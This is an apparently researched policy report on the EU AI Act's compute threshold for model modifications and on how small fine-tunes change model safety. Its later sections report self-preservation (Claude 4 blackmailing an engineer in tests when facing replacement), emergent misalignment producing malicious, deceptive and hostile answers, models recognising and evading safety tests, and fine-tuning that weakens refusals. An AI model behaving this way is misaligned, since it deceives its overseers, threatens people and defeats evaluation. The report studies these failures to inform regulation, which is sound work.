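(6 × *N* × *D*ₘ) / (6 × *N* × *D*ₒ) = *D*ₘ / *D*ₒ

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D*ₘ the number of tokens in the modification and *D*ₒ the number in the original training. For ordinary fine-tuning, a modifier crosses the threshold by using more than a third as many tokens as the original provider.

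Very few businesses have that much text. A fairly large fine-tune might use 100 million tokens, which takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 1/150,000 of the original compute. The modifier would need 50,000 times as much data to reach the threshold.

The annex also gives a hardware-based formula, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. It assumes that an Nvidia H100, a chip for AI training, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of it. At that speed, the 100-million-token fine-tune takes about 24 chip-hours. Reaching the threshold takes about 1.2 million chip-hours, or seven weeks on 1,000 chips.

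### When the modifier doesn't know the original figure

Many providers don't publish their training compute, so the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold when a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the Act presumes such risk. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, the level at which the Commission generally regards a model as general-purpose. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) described the 10²³ figure as current at the end of July 2026.

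| Original model | Its training compute (FLOP) | Threshold if the modifier knows this | Threshold if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion weights, 12 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²³ | 6.0 × 10²² | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 70 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| A model at the systemic-risk limit | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| A much larger model | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

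If the modifier doesn't know the original compute, the threshold is fifty times lower for the largest model in the table and 63 times lower for the 70-billion-weight model. For the 70-billion-weight model, the modifier would reach the lower threshold after training on about 79 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. Two companies could therefore make the same changes to the same model, and only the one that didn't know the original compute would become a provider.

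The reason is that the fallback assumes the smallest original model in each class. This is cautious, and it gives modifiers a reason to find out the real figure, but the provider may keep it secret. According to the FAQ, a provider's documentation for the authorities covers computational resources, while the list of what it must tell companies that build on its model doesn't mention them. A provider that withholds the figure can therefore make its customers more likely to take on duties.

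Outside estimates of compute help only somewhat. The Stack's *Not sure if youve developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be. So for more than a third of these models, specialists couldn't tell whether the compute exceeded 10²³ FLOP, let alone estimate it to within 30%.

The fallback probably affects few companies so far, because the weights of the largest models mostly stay with their providers. It would also be easy to fix, because providers that notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model must report its compute to two significant figures. The AI Office could use that figure to tell a modifier whether it had crossed the threshold.

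### The duties that follow

A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model must prepare the usual documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

The Commission limits these duties to the modification. The new provider must document only what it changed, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data it added. If it releases the result under a free and open-source licence and makes the weights public, it is exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative. None of these duties requires a safety test, so crossing the threshold doesn't lead to re-review for an ordinary model.

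The modifier has much heavier obligations if the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified model does too. It must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can contest the classification, as any provider can, but citing its safeguards won't be enough.

It is hard to see how the duties for systemic-risk models could be limited to the modification. One of the Act's recitals states this limit for general-purpose models as a whole, but the guidelines state it explicitly only for documentation, copyright and data summaries. A modifier can describe its new data separately, but it can't test a model's ability to help with a cyberattack by looking only at what the new data contributed. Aviation regulators have faced the same problem. *On Regulating Downstream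 AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes how a company that wants to alter a certified aircraft, for instance by adding winglets to save fuel, needs a supplemental certificate covering both the new part and its effect on the original design. A modifier of a systemic-risk model would have to do something similar, probably with less knowledge of the original than an aircraft engineer has.

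The modifier may also have to comply before the original provider does, and so might have to add to documentation that doesn't exist yet. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and Endal and colleagues point out that it is unclear what this means for someone who substantially modifies one of those models in the meantime.

### The Commission's argument for a relative threshold

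The Commission could have chosen a fixed number of operations for every model. Its case for a fraction of the original compute goes roughly like this:

1. The compute used to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data.
2. People usually modify a model by training it on additional data.
3. The same modification therefore takes more compute on a larger model, in proportion to the number of weights.
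4. The rule should treat models equally regardless of their size.
5. So the threshold should be relative to the compute used for the original model.

The first premise is a good approximation. The second is true of fine-tuning but not of merging or quantisation. The third follows from the first two, and the fourth seems fair. With a fixed threshold, a company could train a small model on far more new data than a large model before becoming a provider.

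These premises only support a threshold proportional to the number of weights, but the Commission made it proportional to the original compute, which also depends on how much data the original provider used. For example, if two models have 8 billion weights each, and one was trained on 3 trillion tokens and the other on 36 trillion, the thresholds are 1 trillion and 12 trillion new tokens. The same modification takes the same compute on both, but someone modifying the second model can use twelve times as much data before reaching the threshold.

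One possible defence of this is that a model already trained on 36 trillion tokens may change less when it is trained on another trillion. That is plausible if the new data resembles the old, but much less so if it is all about one subject or rewards one kind of behaviour.

The choice of a third, rather than a tenth or a half, doesn't follow from the argument. The Commission chose it because it expects a model modified with this much compute to have changed significantly. It adds that the original provider of a systemic-risk model couldn't reasonably have foreseen the resulting change in risk. Both claims are believable, because five trillion tokens is a lot of training and the original provider has no control over what they contain.

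Exceeding the threshold is a decent sign that a change is large, but these claims concern only modifications above it. To justify exempting smaller modifications, the Commission would also need to show that they rarely cause significant change, and it doesn't try to. Experiments in which a tiny amount of fine-tuning removed a model's safeguards suggest that this second claim is false, at least for systemic risk.

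The Commission describes the rule as "primarily forward-looking". In July 2025 it thought few modifications would meet the criterion, but the number might grow as modifiers used more compute. The most likely candidates are companies that take an openly released model and put it through a long reinforcement-learning stage. Outsiders would have difficulty counting them, because a modifier that crosses the threshold has to notify the Commission only if the model has systemic risk. Otherwise the main public sign would be a summary of its training data.

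### A law firm's fine-tune

In change B, a law firm fine-tunes the 70-billion-weight model on 5,000 letters. The firm does not become the provider of a new model, because it would need about 670,000 times as much compute to reach the known threshold and more than 10,000 times as much to reach the fallback. If it fine-tunes through an API, it probably isn't even the modifier.

The guidelines don't say who is responsible for the modified version. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, reads them as implying that the original provider is still responsible for compliance, even though it didn't make the change. But the Act doesn't require the modifier to tell the provider anything, so the provider may be responsible for documenting changes it doesn't know about. Orrick recommends that providers solve this with contracts that require customers to report modifications,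 let providers audit them, and limit what they may change.

Contracts work reasonably well for a model that a company licenses to known customers, but they are harder to use for an open model that anyone can download. If the provider restricts modification too much, the licence no longer counts as free and open-source under the Act, and the provider loses its exemptions. The guidelines allow proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, but a general duty to report every fine-tune would be hard to justify as such a restriction.

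Orrick sees one exception, which is that a company placing the modified model on the market under its own name may become the provider even below the threshold. Endal and colleagues describe a business that worried about this. It sold a chatbot platform built on OpenAI's GPT-4 under its own brand, having changed only the prompts and connected the model to customers' documents. It concluded that it was not a model provider because its changes didn't significantly affect the model's risk. That conclusion is probably compatible with Orrick's exception, since the business was selling a system that contained GPT-4, not a modified GPT-4. A company that uploaded fine-tuned weights under a new name would be in a weaker position.

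Endal and colleagues suggest two ways for businesses to handle the uncertainty. A cautious company can document every adaptation as though it were already a provider. A more pragmatic one can do this only when a change clearly alters the model's behaviour, generality or risk, or exceeds the compute threshold, but it may have to justify that decision later. For the law firm, a page recording the data and settings would take almost no effort to write and would be useful if problems with the model appeared.

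### Several modifiers in a row

Developers who work with open models often build on each other's versions. Suppose one company downloads the 70-billion-weight model, trains it with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and publishes the result. A second company then trains that version with another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and publishes it too. Each company stayed below the threshold of 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so neither is a provider.

Together the two modifiers have added 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost two-thirds of the original compute and enough to take the model past the systemic-risk limit of 10²⁵. If the original provider had done all this training, it would have had to notify the Commission. A single modifier that did it all would also have had to notify, because it would have become the provider and had to count the original compute as well as its own. With two modifiers, the model is just as likely to be dangerous, but nobody clearly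 has a duty to notify. The original provider's lifecycle includes only work done by it or on its behalf.

The threshold may rise along the chain. The guidelines do not make clear whether "the original model" means, for the second company, the first model or the version it downloaded. If it means the downloaded version, each modifier can use more compute than the last. If five modifiers each added 30% to the compute of the model they received, the total would be 3.7 times the original, and modifiers would have supplied 73% of it without any of them becoming a provider.

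One company could try the same thing alone by splitting a large modification into stages. Orrick notes that the guidelines don't settle whether one modifier's successive changes count together toward the threshold. It advises companies to keep a running total of the compute they use, since the Act elsewhere counts compute cumulatively. That seems right, and a company that split its training only to avoid the threshold would have a weak case. A running total is much harder to apply across companies that have never dealt with each other.

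EU food law offers a partial solution. Williams and colleagues explain that every food business must be able to identify who supplied a product and which businesses it went to, so that authorities can trace a contaminated ingredient in both directions. They suggest that AI regulators could require modifiers to record which model they started from and how they changed it. If the records also included compute, the second company in the chain would know that its training would take the model past 10²⁵. The Commission could then treat whoever crosses that limit as the provider, however small its own contribution. This might be harsh on the last modifier, but it would at least give one company a reason to check the model's total compute.

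### Distillation into a new model

Distillation falls outside the one-third rule if the developer starts with fresh weights. A company that trains a small model to imitate a large one hasn't altered the large one, so it isn't a modifier. If the small model is general-purpose, the company is the provider of a new model.

But the small model may not count as general-purpose, because the Commission's usual test also depends on compute. Suppose the company trains a model with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens written by the 70-billion-weight model. Training takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, about half of the 10²³ that would normally make the model general-purpose. Generating the tokens with the larger model takes another 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, but this probably doesn't count under the narrower definition. The compute that trained the larger model doesn't count under either definition.

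The new model might still write, translate and program fairly well, since it learned from a model that could. Under the guidelines, a model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if, exceptionally, it shows significant generality. Such exceptions may become common as distillation improves.

More often, a developer takes a small open model and fine-tunes it on a stronger model's answers, a form of distillation. This is a modification of the small model. If that model has 8 billion weights and was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, training it on a billion tokens of answers adds one part in 15,000 to its compute. That is far below the threshold, although most of the model's improvement came from a system that may have taken a thousand times as much compute to train. Endal and colleagues cite two scholars, Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, who would class distillation as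 a substantial modification, along with fine-tuning and changes to a model's core architecture. Their approach would cover such cases regardless of compute, but it would also turn a great many small developers into providers.

### California's absolute threshold

California nearly adopted a fixed threshold in SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned one of them with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model.

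For the smallest covered models, the Californian threshold would have been close to the Commission's, since a third of 10²⁶ FLOP is 3.3 × 10²⁵. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would have been 6% of the original compute, compared with 33% in the EU. A fixed threshold becomes a smaller share of the original compute as models grow, so legislators would have to raise it from time to time or accept that more and more modifiers would cross it. However, modifiers can check their own compute against a fixed threshold without knowing how much the original provider used, so the rule needs no fallback for cases where that figure is unknown.

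SB 1047 was also clearer about changes below the threshold. It classed a lightly fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" and required the original developer to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as an attack causing mass casualties. The developer's safety plan also had to address what others might do to the model after training. If the law firm had fine-tuned a model large enough for the bill to cover, the original developer would therefore have had some responsibility for the firm's version. This was a problem for developers of open models, who would have been partly responsible for changes they couldn't see or prevent.

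### Other ways to regulate modifiers

Williams and colleagues compare three approaches: regulating modifiers directly, making original developers guard against harmful modifications, and relying on voluntary guidance and ordinary liability law. They recommend issuing guidance now, including modification risks in any rules for original developers, and regulating modifiers only if those steps are not enough.

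Rules for original developers have an advantage because these companies are few and have money and expertise. A developer could test what happens when someone fine-tunes its model, leave a safety margin for likely modifications, check who its customers are, and withdraw access from those who train on data about weapons. Developers could also be required to block fine-tuning above 10% of the original compute or make additional checks before allowing it. Much of this is impractical once the weights are public. Such rules could also encourage developers to ban useful modifications or monitor their customers too closely.

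For direct regulation, they want criteria that track risk, are easy to measure, are hard to evade and don't cover too many people. Compute is easy to measure, at least when the original figure is public. It does worse on the other three, because a modifier can stop just short of the threshold and a change that uses little compute can remove a model's safeguards. They considered many alternatives, including company size, data type and the improvement in test scores. Test scores are a better guide to some risks, but nobody can know them until after the modification.

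Their own proposal combines several criteria and applies only if the original model is already regulated. A modifier would then have duties if it knowingly altered the safeguards significantly or had other reasons to believe the risk may have become unacceptable. These could include a warning from the original developer, much better performance in a dangerous field, or heavy use of compute. The modifier would have to register and then show either that the risk is still acceptable or that it has added enough protection.

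Williams and colleagues treat compute as only one warning sign and propose starting its threshold "very high", for example at 10% of the threshold that brings original models into the regime. With the EU's systemic-risk limit, that would be 10²⁴ FLOP. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, this is 0.2% of the original compute, and the Commission's one-third threshold is about 170 times higher.

The proposal would cover someone who deliberately removes the safeguards from a powerful open model and publishes the result. Removing them may take only a few hours of computing, so under the Commission's criterion that person would probably have no duties as a model provider. People with criminal plans wouldn't register, but a regulator could act against those who openly distribute the modified models.

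A rule against knowingly altering safeguards is less useful against accidents. If fine-tuning on the law firm's letters happened to make the model more willing to answer dangerous requests, the firm would not have altered the safeguards knowingly, and without testing the model it would have no reason to suspect a problem. A short safety test after every fine-tune of a regulated model would find some of these cases. The original provider could supply the test and run it automatically for customers who use its API, so the firm wouldn't need its own expertise.

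## How much a small amount of training can change a model

The one-third rule exempts nearly every fine-tune, which is reasonable only if a small amount of training rarely changes a model much. Experiments since 2023 have found several cases where a small amount of training changed a model a lot. In other cases, training changed the model less than its designers wanted, or identical training gave different results each time. Overall, the training data predicts the change in a model's behaviour better than the amount of training does, though still not very well.

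### Harmless data that weakens refusals

In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, and that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instruction data can also weaken it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites four later papers with similar results for harmless data. One explanation, from research that the same paper reviews, is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and a small share of the weights. *SafeTune* (2026) gives a similar account, in which ordinary training overwrites the part of the network where safety behaviour is concentrated.

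In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, an open multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on 1,800 harmless instructions, 600 each in English, Korean and Chinese. They repeated the training with three random seeds. Before and after training, they gave the model 291 harmful requests in each language and used an automatic classifier to flag unsafe answers and count refusals.

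| Language | In the training data? | Flagged answers before | Change (points) | Refusals before | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 6.9% | +0.9, within chance | 71.1% | −5.3 |
| Korean | Yes | 5.2% | +12.7 | 59.8% | −10.3 |
| Chinese | Yes | 8.6% | +4.4 | 66.3% | −8.1 |
| Swahili | No | 6.2% | +0.3, within chance | 50.9% | −9.3 |

If the examples averaged 300 tokens, the three passes through the data took about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. That is roughly a millionth of the Commission's lower fallback threshold, which applies when modifiers don't know how much compute training the original model used.

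The amount of data was also a poor guide to how much the model would change. Training on 600 examples in a single language, a third of the data, still raised the Korean rate by 7 to 12 points. Training with no Korean examples also raised it, to about 18%. Training with half as many passes through the data raised the English rate by 4.8 points, although the full training had not detectably changed it.

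Nikkumbh and colleagues also tested whether the distance the weights moved could explain the result. They made two random changes to the weights, each matching the size of the fine-tune's change in every part of the network. The Korean rate changed by 0.3 points in either direction, compared with a rise of 14.1 points for the real fine-tune with the same seed. A regulator therefore could not tell whether the model had become less safe just by measuring how far its weights had moved.

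The damage seems real but smaller than the table suggests, because the classifier exaggerated it. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers without knowing which version of the model had produced them. Their ratings showed rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, compared with the classifier's 14.1. One of the researchers had earlier read other samples and detected no rise. On Korean answers to harmless questions, the classifier's flag rate was 5.5 points higher for the new model, so the classifier was probably reacting partly to a change in style. The model is also tiny by current standards.

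The law firm in change B could therefore weaken its model's refusals with letters that contain nothing objectionable.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws in response to requests that had not asked for flawed code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes how the models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed hostile preferences on subjects unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code didn't show it, and neither did models trained on insecure code presented as teaching material. The second comparison matters most here, because training on flawed code did not cause the effect when the user had a good reason to want the code.

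The size of the effect is disputed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the best-known results came from eight questions that the original team picked because the answers were interesting. The misalignment rate was 20% on those questions but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 unfinished sentences for models to complete, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote that the speaker would find the person and threaten them with a gun.

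They trained each model for one pass through 5,400 insecure code examples and compared it with a version of the same model trained on secure code. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that Betley and colleagues had used, where misaligned answers rose by 13.4 points on the main test and 23.1 points on a test of deception. Of 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it with both of the random seeds tried, and three more showed it with only one. Those two were among the largest models tested, and no model below 200 billion weights showed the effect consistently. Thirteen models are too few to establish a size limit, but the pattern is a reason not to rely heavily on reassuring results from small models.

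*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which reviews earlier work, instead describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and training methods. Part of the disagreement is probably about definitions. Schreiber and Goldstein count only the difference between insecure and secure code, and they require it to appear twice. They also mostly use code, while other researchers have found stronger effects from bad medical advice. The form of the misbehaviour also varies with the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things directly.

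These experiments are a severe problem for compute thresholds. If the code examples averaged 300 tokens, the fine-tune used about 1.6 million tokens, or about a ten-millionth of the roughly 15 trillion that DeepSeek used to train the underlying model. After 8 of the 40 training steps, or about 1,000 examples, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task and showed no detectable misalignment. By the last step, it was 3 to 4 points worse than the secure-code version on a ten-point scale. A threshold that separated the model at step 8 from the model at the last step would have to lie between a fifty-millionth and a ten-millionth of the original compute, and it still would not distinguish training on secure code from training on insecure code.

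Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't save intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. The lower rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance, with the same data and almost the same compute.

According to one study, emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. Stopping early prevented it in five of the seven cases while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. This is encouraging for careful developers, but someone has to test for misalignment to know when to stop. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that, in an appendix to the same study, early stopping removed the misalignment in one model but only hid it in another.

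### A cheap reinforcement-learning stage

Change C adds agent skills through reinforcement learning. The best public figures on the cost of such a stage come from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built on its general-purpose model V3 and released in January 2025. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, gives V3's training time and cost. A Reuters report carried by CTV News gives the length of R1's training and the number of chips used, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives R1's training cost. DeepSeek trained both models on the same type of chip, so the figures are easy to compare.

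| Training | Chip-hours | Cost | Share of V3's chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3, the base model | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 | 100% |
| R1, 80 hours on 512 chips | 40,960 | About $82,000 at V3's hourly price | 1.5% |
| R1, as priced by DeepSeek | About 147,000 at V3's hourly price | $294,000 | 5.3% |

The two figures for R1 presumably differ because the full price covers earlier runs as well as the last one. Even the larger figure is less than a sixth of the one-third threshold. Chip-hours are only a rough substitute for operations, but reinforcement learning usually uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does, so the share of operations was probably even smaller.

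In DeepSeek's original report, an experimental version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for US school students, during reinforcement learning. It reached 86.7% when it answered each question many times and only its most common answer counted. Particle.news' *Nature Publishes DeepSeek R1 Paper, Detailing $294,000 Training and H800 Cluster* gives 86.7% as R1's score without mentioning the repeated answers. Another company that did the same training on V3 would have turned an ordinary chatbot into a strong reasoning model without becoming a provider under the compute criterion.

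R1's low share is no longer typical of the largest models. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had done reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training. A modifier that did this to someone else's model would use far more than a third of the original training compute. But developers rarely publish how they divide compute between stages, so outsiders can't calculate a reliable average for the models of late 2026. Smaller companies can also still run a stage that uses as little compute as R1's.

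New skills can take a model into situations that its safety training never covered. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's own models, attributes some of Claude 4's worst test results to such a gap. In fictional scenarios where the model worked as an agent and faced replacement, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer. Nearly all of its safety training had consisted of conversations without tools, which had been enough for a chatbot. The researchers considered whether other parts of the training had taught this behavior, but concluded that it resulted largely from the gap in safety training. For change C, a provider should therefore consider whether the old safeguards still cover what the model can do, even if the new stage teaches nothing harmful.

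### Compressed copies

The experiment with random changes gives some reason to expect quantisation, one form of change E, to do less damage than a fine-tune that moves the weights equally far, because rounding errors don't push the weights towards any particular behaviour. But rounding to 4 bits leaves only 16 possible values for each weight within a group, so it can move the weights much further than a small fine-tune does.

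Rounding could also undo part of a model's safety training. Suppose a format can store only multiples of 0.01, and safety training raised a weight from 0.031 to 0.034. Both values round to 0.03, so that adjustment disappears. Larger adjustments would survive, as would small ones that cross a rounding boundary. Whether the model still refuses dangerous requests depends on how many adjustments disappear and how much they mattered, which nobody can work out from the number of bits. A capability test wouldn't show whether refusals survived either, because abilities from pre-training may depend on larger differences between weights and so survive rounding even when refusals don't.

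Distillation, in which one model learns from another, carries a different risk. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Cloud and colleagues in which the second model picked up the first one's misalignment. A provider that distils a faulty model may therefore copy the fault. Even if the original model is good, the provider still has to check that the new model learned its refusals as well as its skills.

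### Training that changes less than intended

Small fine-tunes do not always have broad effects. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on a little good data sometimes makes a model safe, but that the obvious data often does not. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in fictional dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

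| Training data | Approximate tokens | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| More of those | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations in which a user has the dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million | 1% |
| The advice conversations, without a final rewrite of the answers | 3 million | 19% |

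The advice data worked as well as a dataset 28 times as large that closely resembled the test. The datasets in the last two rows were about the same size and differed mainly in whether Claude had revised the answers to fit Anthropic's published principles for the model, but the misbehaviour rates differed by a factor of 19.

Training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehaviour in the test but not in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes problems harder to detect without doing much to remove them. A reviewer who repeated only the original test would conclude that the provider had fixed the problem.

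In December, Lindsey (2026) was more pessimistic about Anthropic's alignment training as a whole in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that the training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, in which the broad effects came only after many datasets had failed to produce them.

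The effects of training can also fade. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about misbehaving AI before later training stages. The model behaved worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but this tended to disappear after reasoning training, and the researchers found no comparable effect in more realistic tests of chat and agent tasks. But in Anthropic's experiments, improvements from training on documents about its principles lasted through reinforcement learning. A provider therefore can't assume that a later stage will preserve or erase the effects of an earlier one.

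Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, found that small amounts of training can bring broad improvements too. They had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery, and each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The best methods also worked on a held-out test, in long conversations and on larger models. Half an hour on a chip of this kind is about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the Commission's hardware formula. Repairing a model's safety can therefore take about as much compute as damaging it, so the two can't be distinguished by compute.

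It would be useful to predict which narrow training will have broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes several competing explanations, but the question remains open because researchers have tested each on different data, models and training set-ups.

### The same training, run again

Some of the difference between two versions is due to chance, and an average score can hide it. In Choi and colleagues' work on detectors of false answers, the example used earlier for change A, 27 of the 36 combinations of model and data size had an average score above the required 0.70. But in 15 of those 27, more than one run in ten scored below 0.70.

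A training procedure that worked reliably on one dataset also often failed on another. Choi and colleagues trained the model BERT-base 59 times on questions and answers without a failure, but the same procedure failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogues. A fine-tuning service does something similar when it applies one procedure to many customers' data. But changing the procedure can help. Training Mistral-7B for longer in smaller steps, along with some other changes, reduced its failures from 21% of runs to 2%.

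Studies of language models have found smaller variations, which are still large enough to affect a review:

- In *InstructReplay* (2026), three runs of one method lowered a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 4.56, 4.56 and 0.35 points.
- In *From Acting to Learning* (2026), four repeats with the same seed on the same physical chips all produced different weights from the originals. The success rate didn't change in one case and fell by 4.7 points in another.
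- In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), five fine-tunes on different samples of the same documents agreed closely. The share of answers with a particular coding habit was between 82% and 86% in all of them.

A model's performance also depends on when its training stops. Across 75 fine-tuning runs in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the best and worst checkpoints of the same run typically differed by 3.5 points in accuracy. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes checkpoints from two reinforcement-learning runs that passed from 14 to at least 18 of 19 tests.

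In the MMLU example, a provider whose plan allowed a loss of one point would have failed twice and passed once without doing anything differently. The recipe card that Choi and colleagues propose would show this variation, but it takes many runs. To show with 90% confidence that fewer than one run in ten fails, a provider needs at least 22 runs, all successful. To show with 99% confidence that fewer than one in a hundred fails, it needs at least 459, again all successful.

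Repeating a training run dozens of times is practical for small models. On the researchers' hardware, 59 runs took under seven minutes for BERT-base and about 2.6 hours for Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion weights. It is impractical for a large reinforcement-learning stage. Repeating R1's 80-hour run 59 times would take 2.4 million chip-hours, almost as many as DeepSeek needed to train the base model. The provider can't learn much about how reliable the procedure is for such stages, so it has to test the particular checkpoint it intends to release.

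### What each proxy predicts

| Proxy | What it gets right | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A provider can estimate it beforehand, and a very large amount makes a significant change likely | Secure and insecure code cost the same, and R1's large gain used about 5% of the base model's chip-hours |
| Amount of data | More data of one kind can strengthen its effect, as in the fall from 3% to 1% for Claude | Three million tokens matched 85 million, and 600 harmless examples weakened a model's safety |
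| Type of change | It indicates which tests to repeat, such as tests with tools after agent training | Fine-tuning can damage a model, repair it or do very little |
| Content of the data | It separates insecure code from secure code | Harmless data can weaken refusals, and good examples may teach only the test |

Compute is the easiest of these measures to write into law, but when a modification uses a ten-millionth of the original compute, that figure is almost useless for deciding whether the modification needs a review.

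The content of the training data is the best predictor of how a model will change, but it is hard to use as a trigger for review. Somebody would have to read the data, which may be confidential, and decide what a model is likely to learn from it. Most reviewers who knew about the earlier experiments could identify insecure code as a risk, but before those experiments few would have predicted that training on it would make a model hostile, or that training on an English and Chinese dataset would weaken a model's refusals in Korean. A rule based on content would work for known dangers but would have to be expanded whenever a new one was found.

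### Testing after every change

A direct alternative is to extend the Code of Practice's lighter tests to every change, followed by a full review if the results are bad. Schreiber and Goldstein's misalignment test uses 720 answers. If each is 300 tokens long, a model with 70 billion weights needs about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to generate them, or 1% of the compute for the law firm's fine-tune. Grading the answers adds to this, but compute is clearly not the main obstacle.

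Such tests would have caught several of the failures above, including GPT-4o's hostility and the rise in unsafe Korean answers. Developers already use small tests in a similar way. The Copilot team, for example, ran its 19-test set on many nearby checkpoints to find good ones without a full evaluation each time.

An English test would have missed most of the harm in Korean. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update after its checks failed to catch how flattering the model had become. Small changes are also hard to measure. With 291 requests, a rise in unsafe answers from 5% to 7% is only about six more answers, which could easily be chance. If the test relies on an automatic grader, a change in style can look like a change in safety.

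Capable models may also recognise when they are being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by an interpretability researcher, recounts how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests, partly because it had become much better at telling when it was being tested. Training can also hide a fault in other ways. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites work in which three methods for reducing misalignment made it rarer, but particular prompts, a few of them innocent, could still trigger it. A short test would probably not include those prompts. Lindsey also expects faults to become harder to catch by reading what models write, since newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

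A bad result on a short test is therefore much more informative than a good one. A good result is probably enough for the law firm, because its model only drafts letters that a lawyer reads. Skipping the full assessment because of a good result would be reckless for an agent that has just learned to use tools, since the test would have to cover abilities that the provider is still discovering. Short tests could replace compute for finding harmful small changes, but the provider would still need a separate reason to review a change like the agent's, however well the model scored.

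## Triggers based on capability, elapsed time or release

Re-review can also depend on the release of a new version, a gain in capability, or the time since the last review. None of these triggers depends on how much compute a change used, so a modification that used little compute can set off any of them. Governments have mostly chosen release, which is the easiest of the three for outsiders to see. AI companies' own safety policies rely more on capability and time.

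### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Under AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, and another for "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model".

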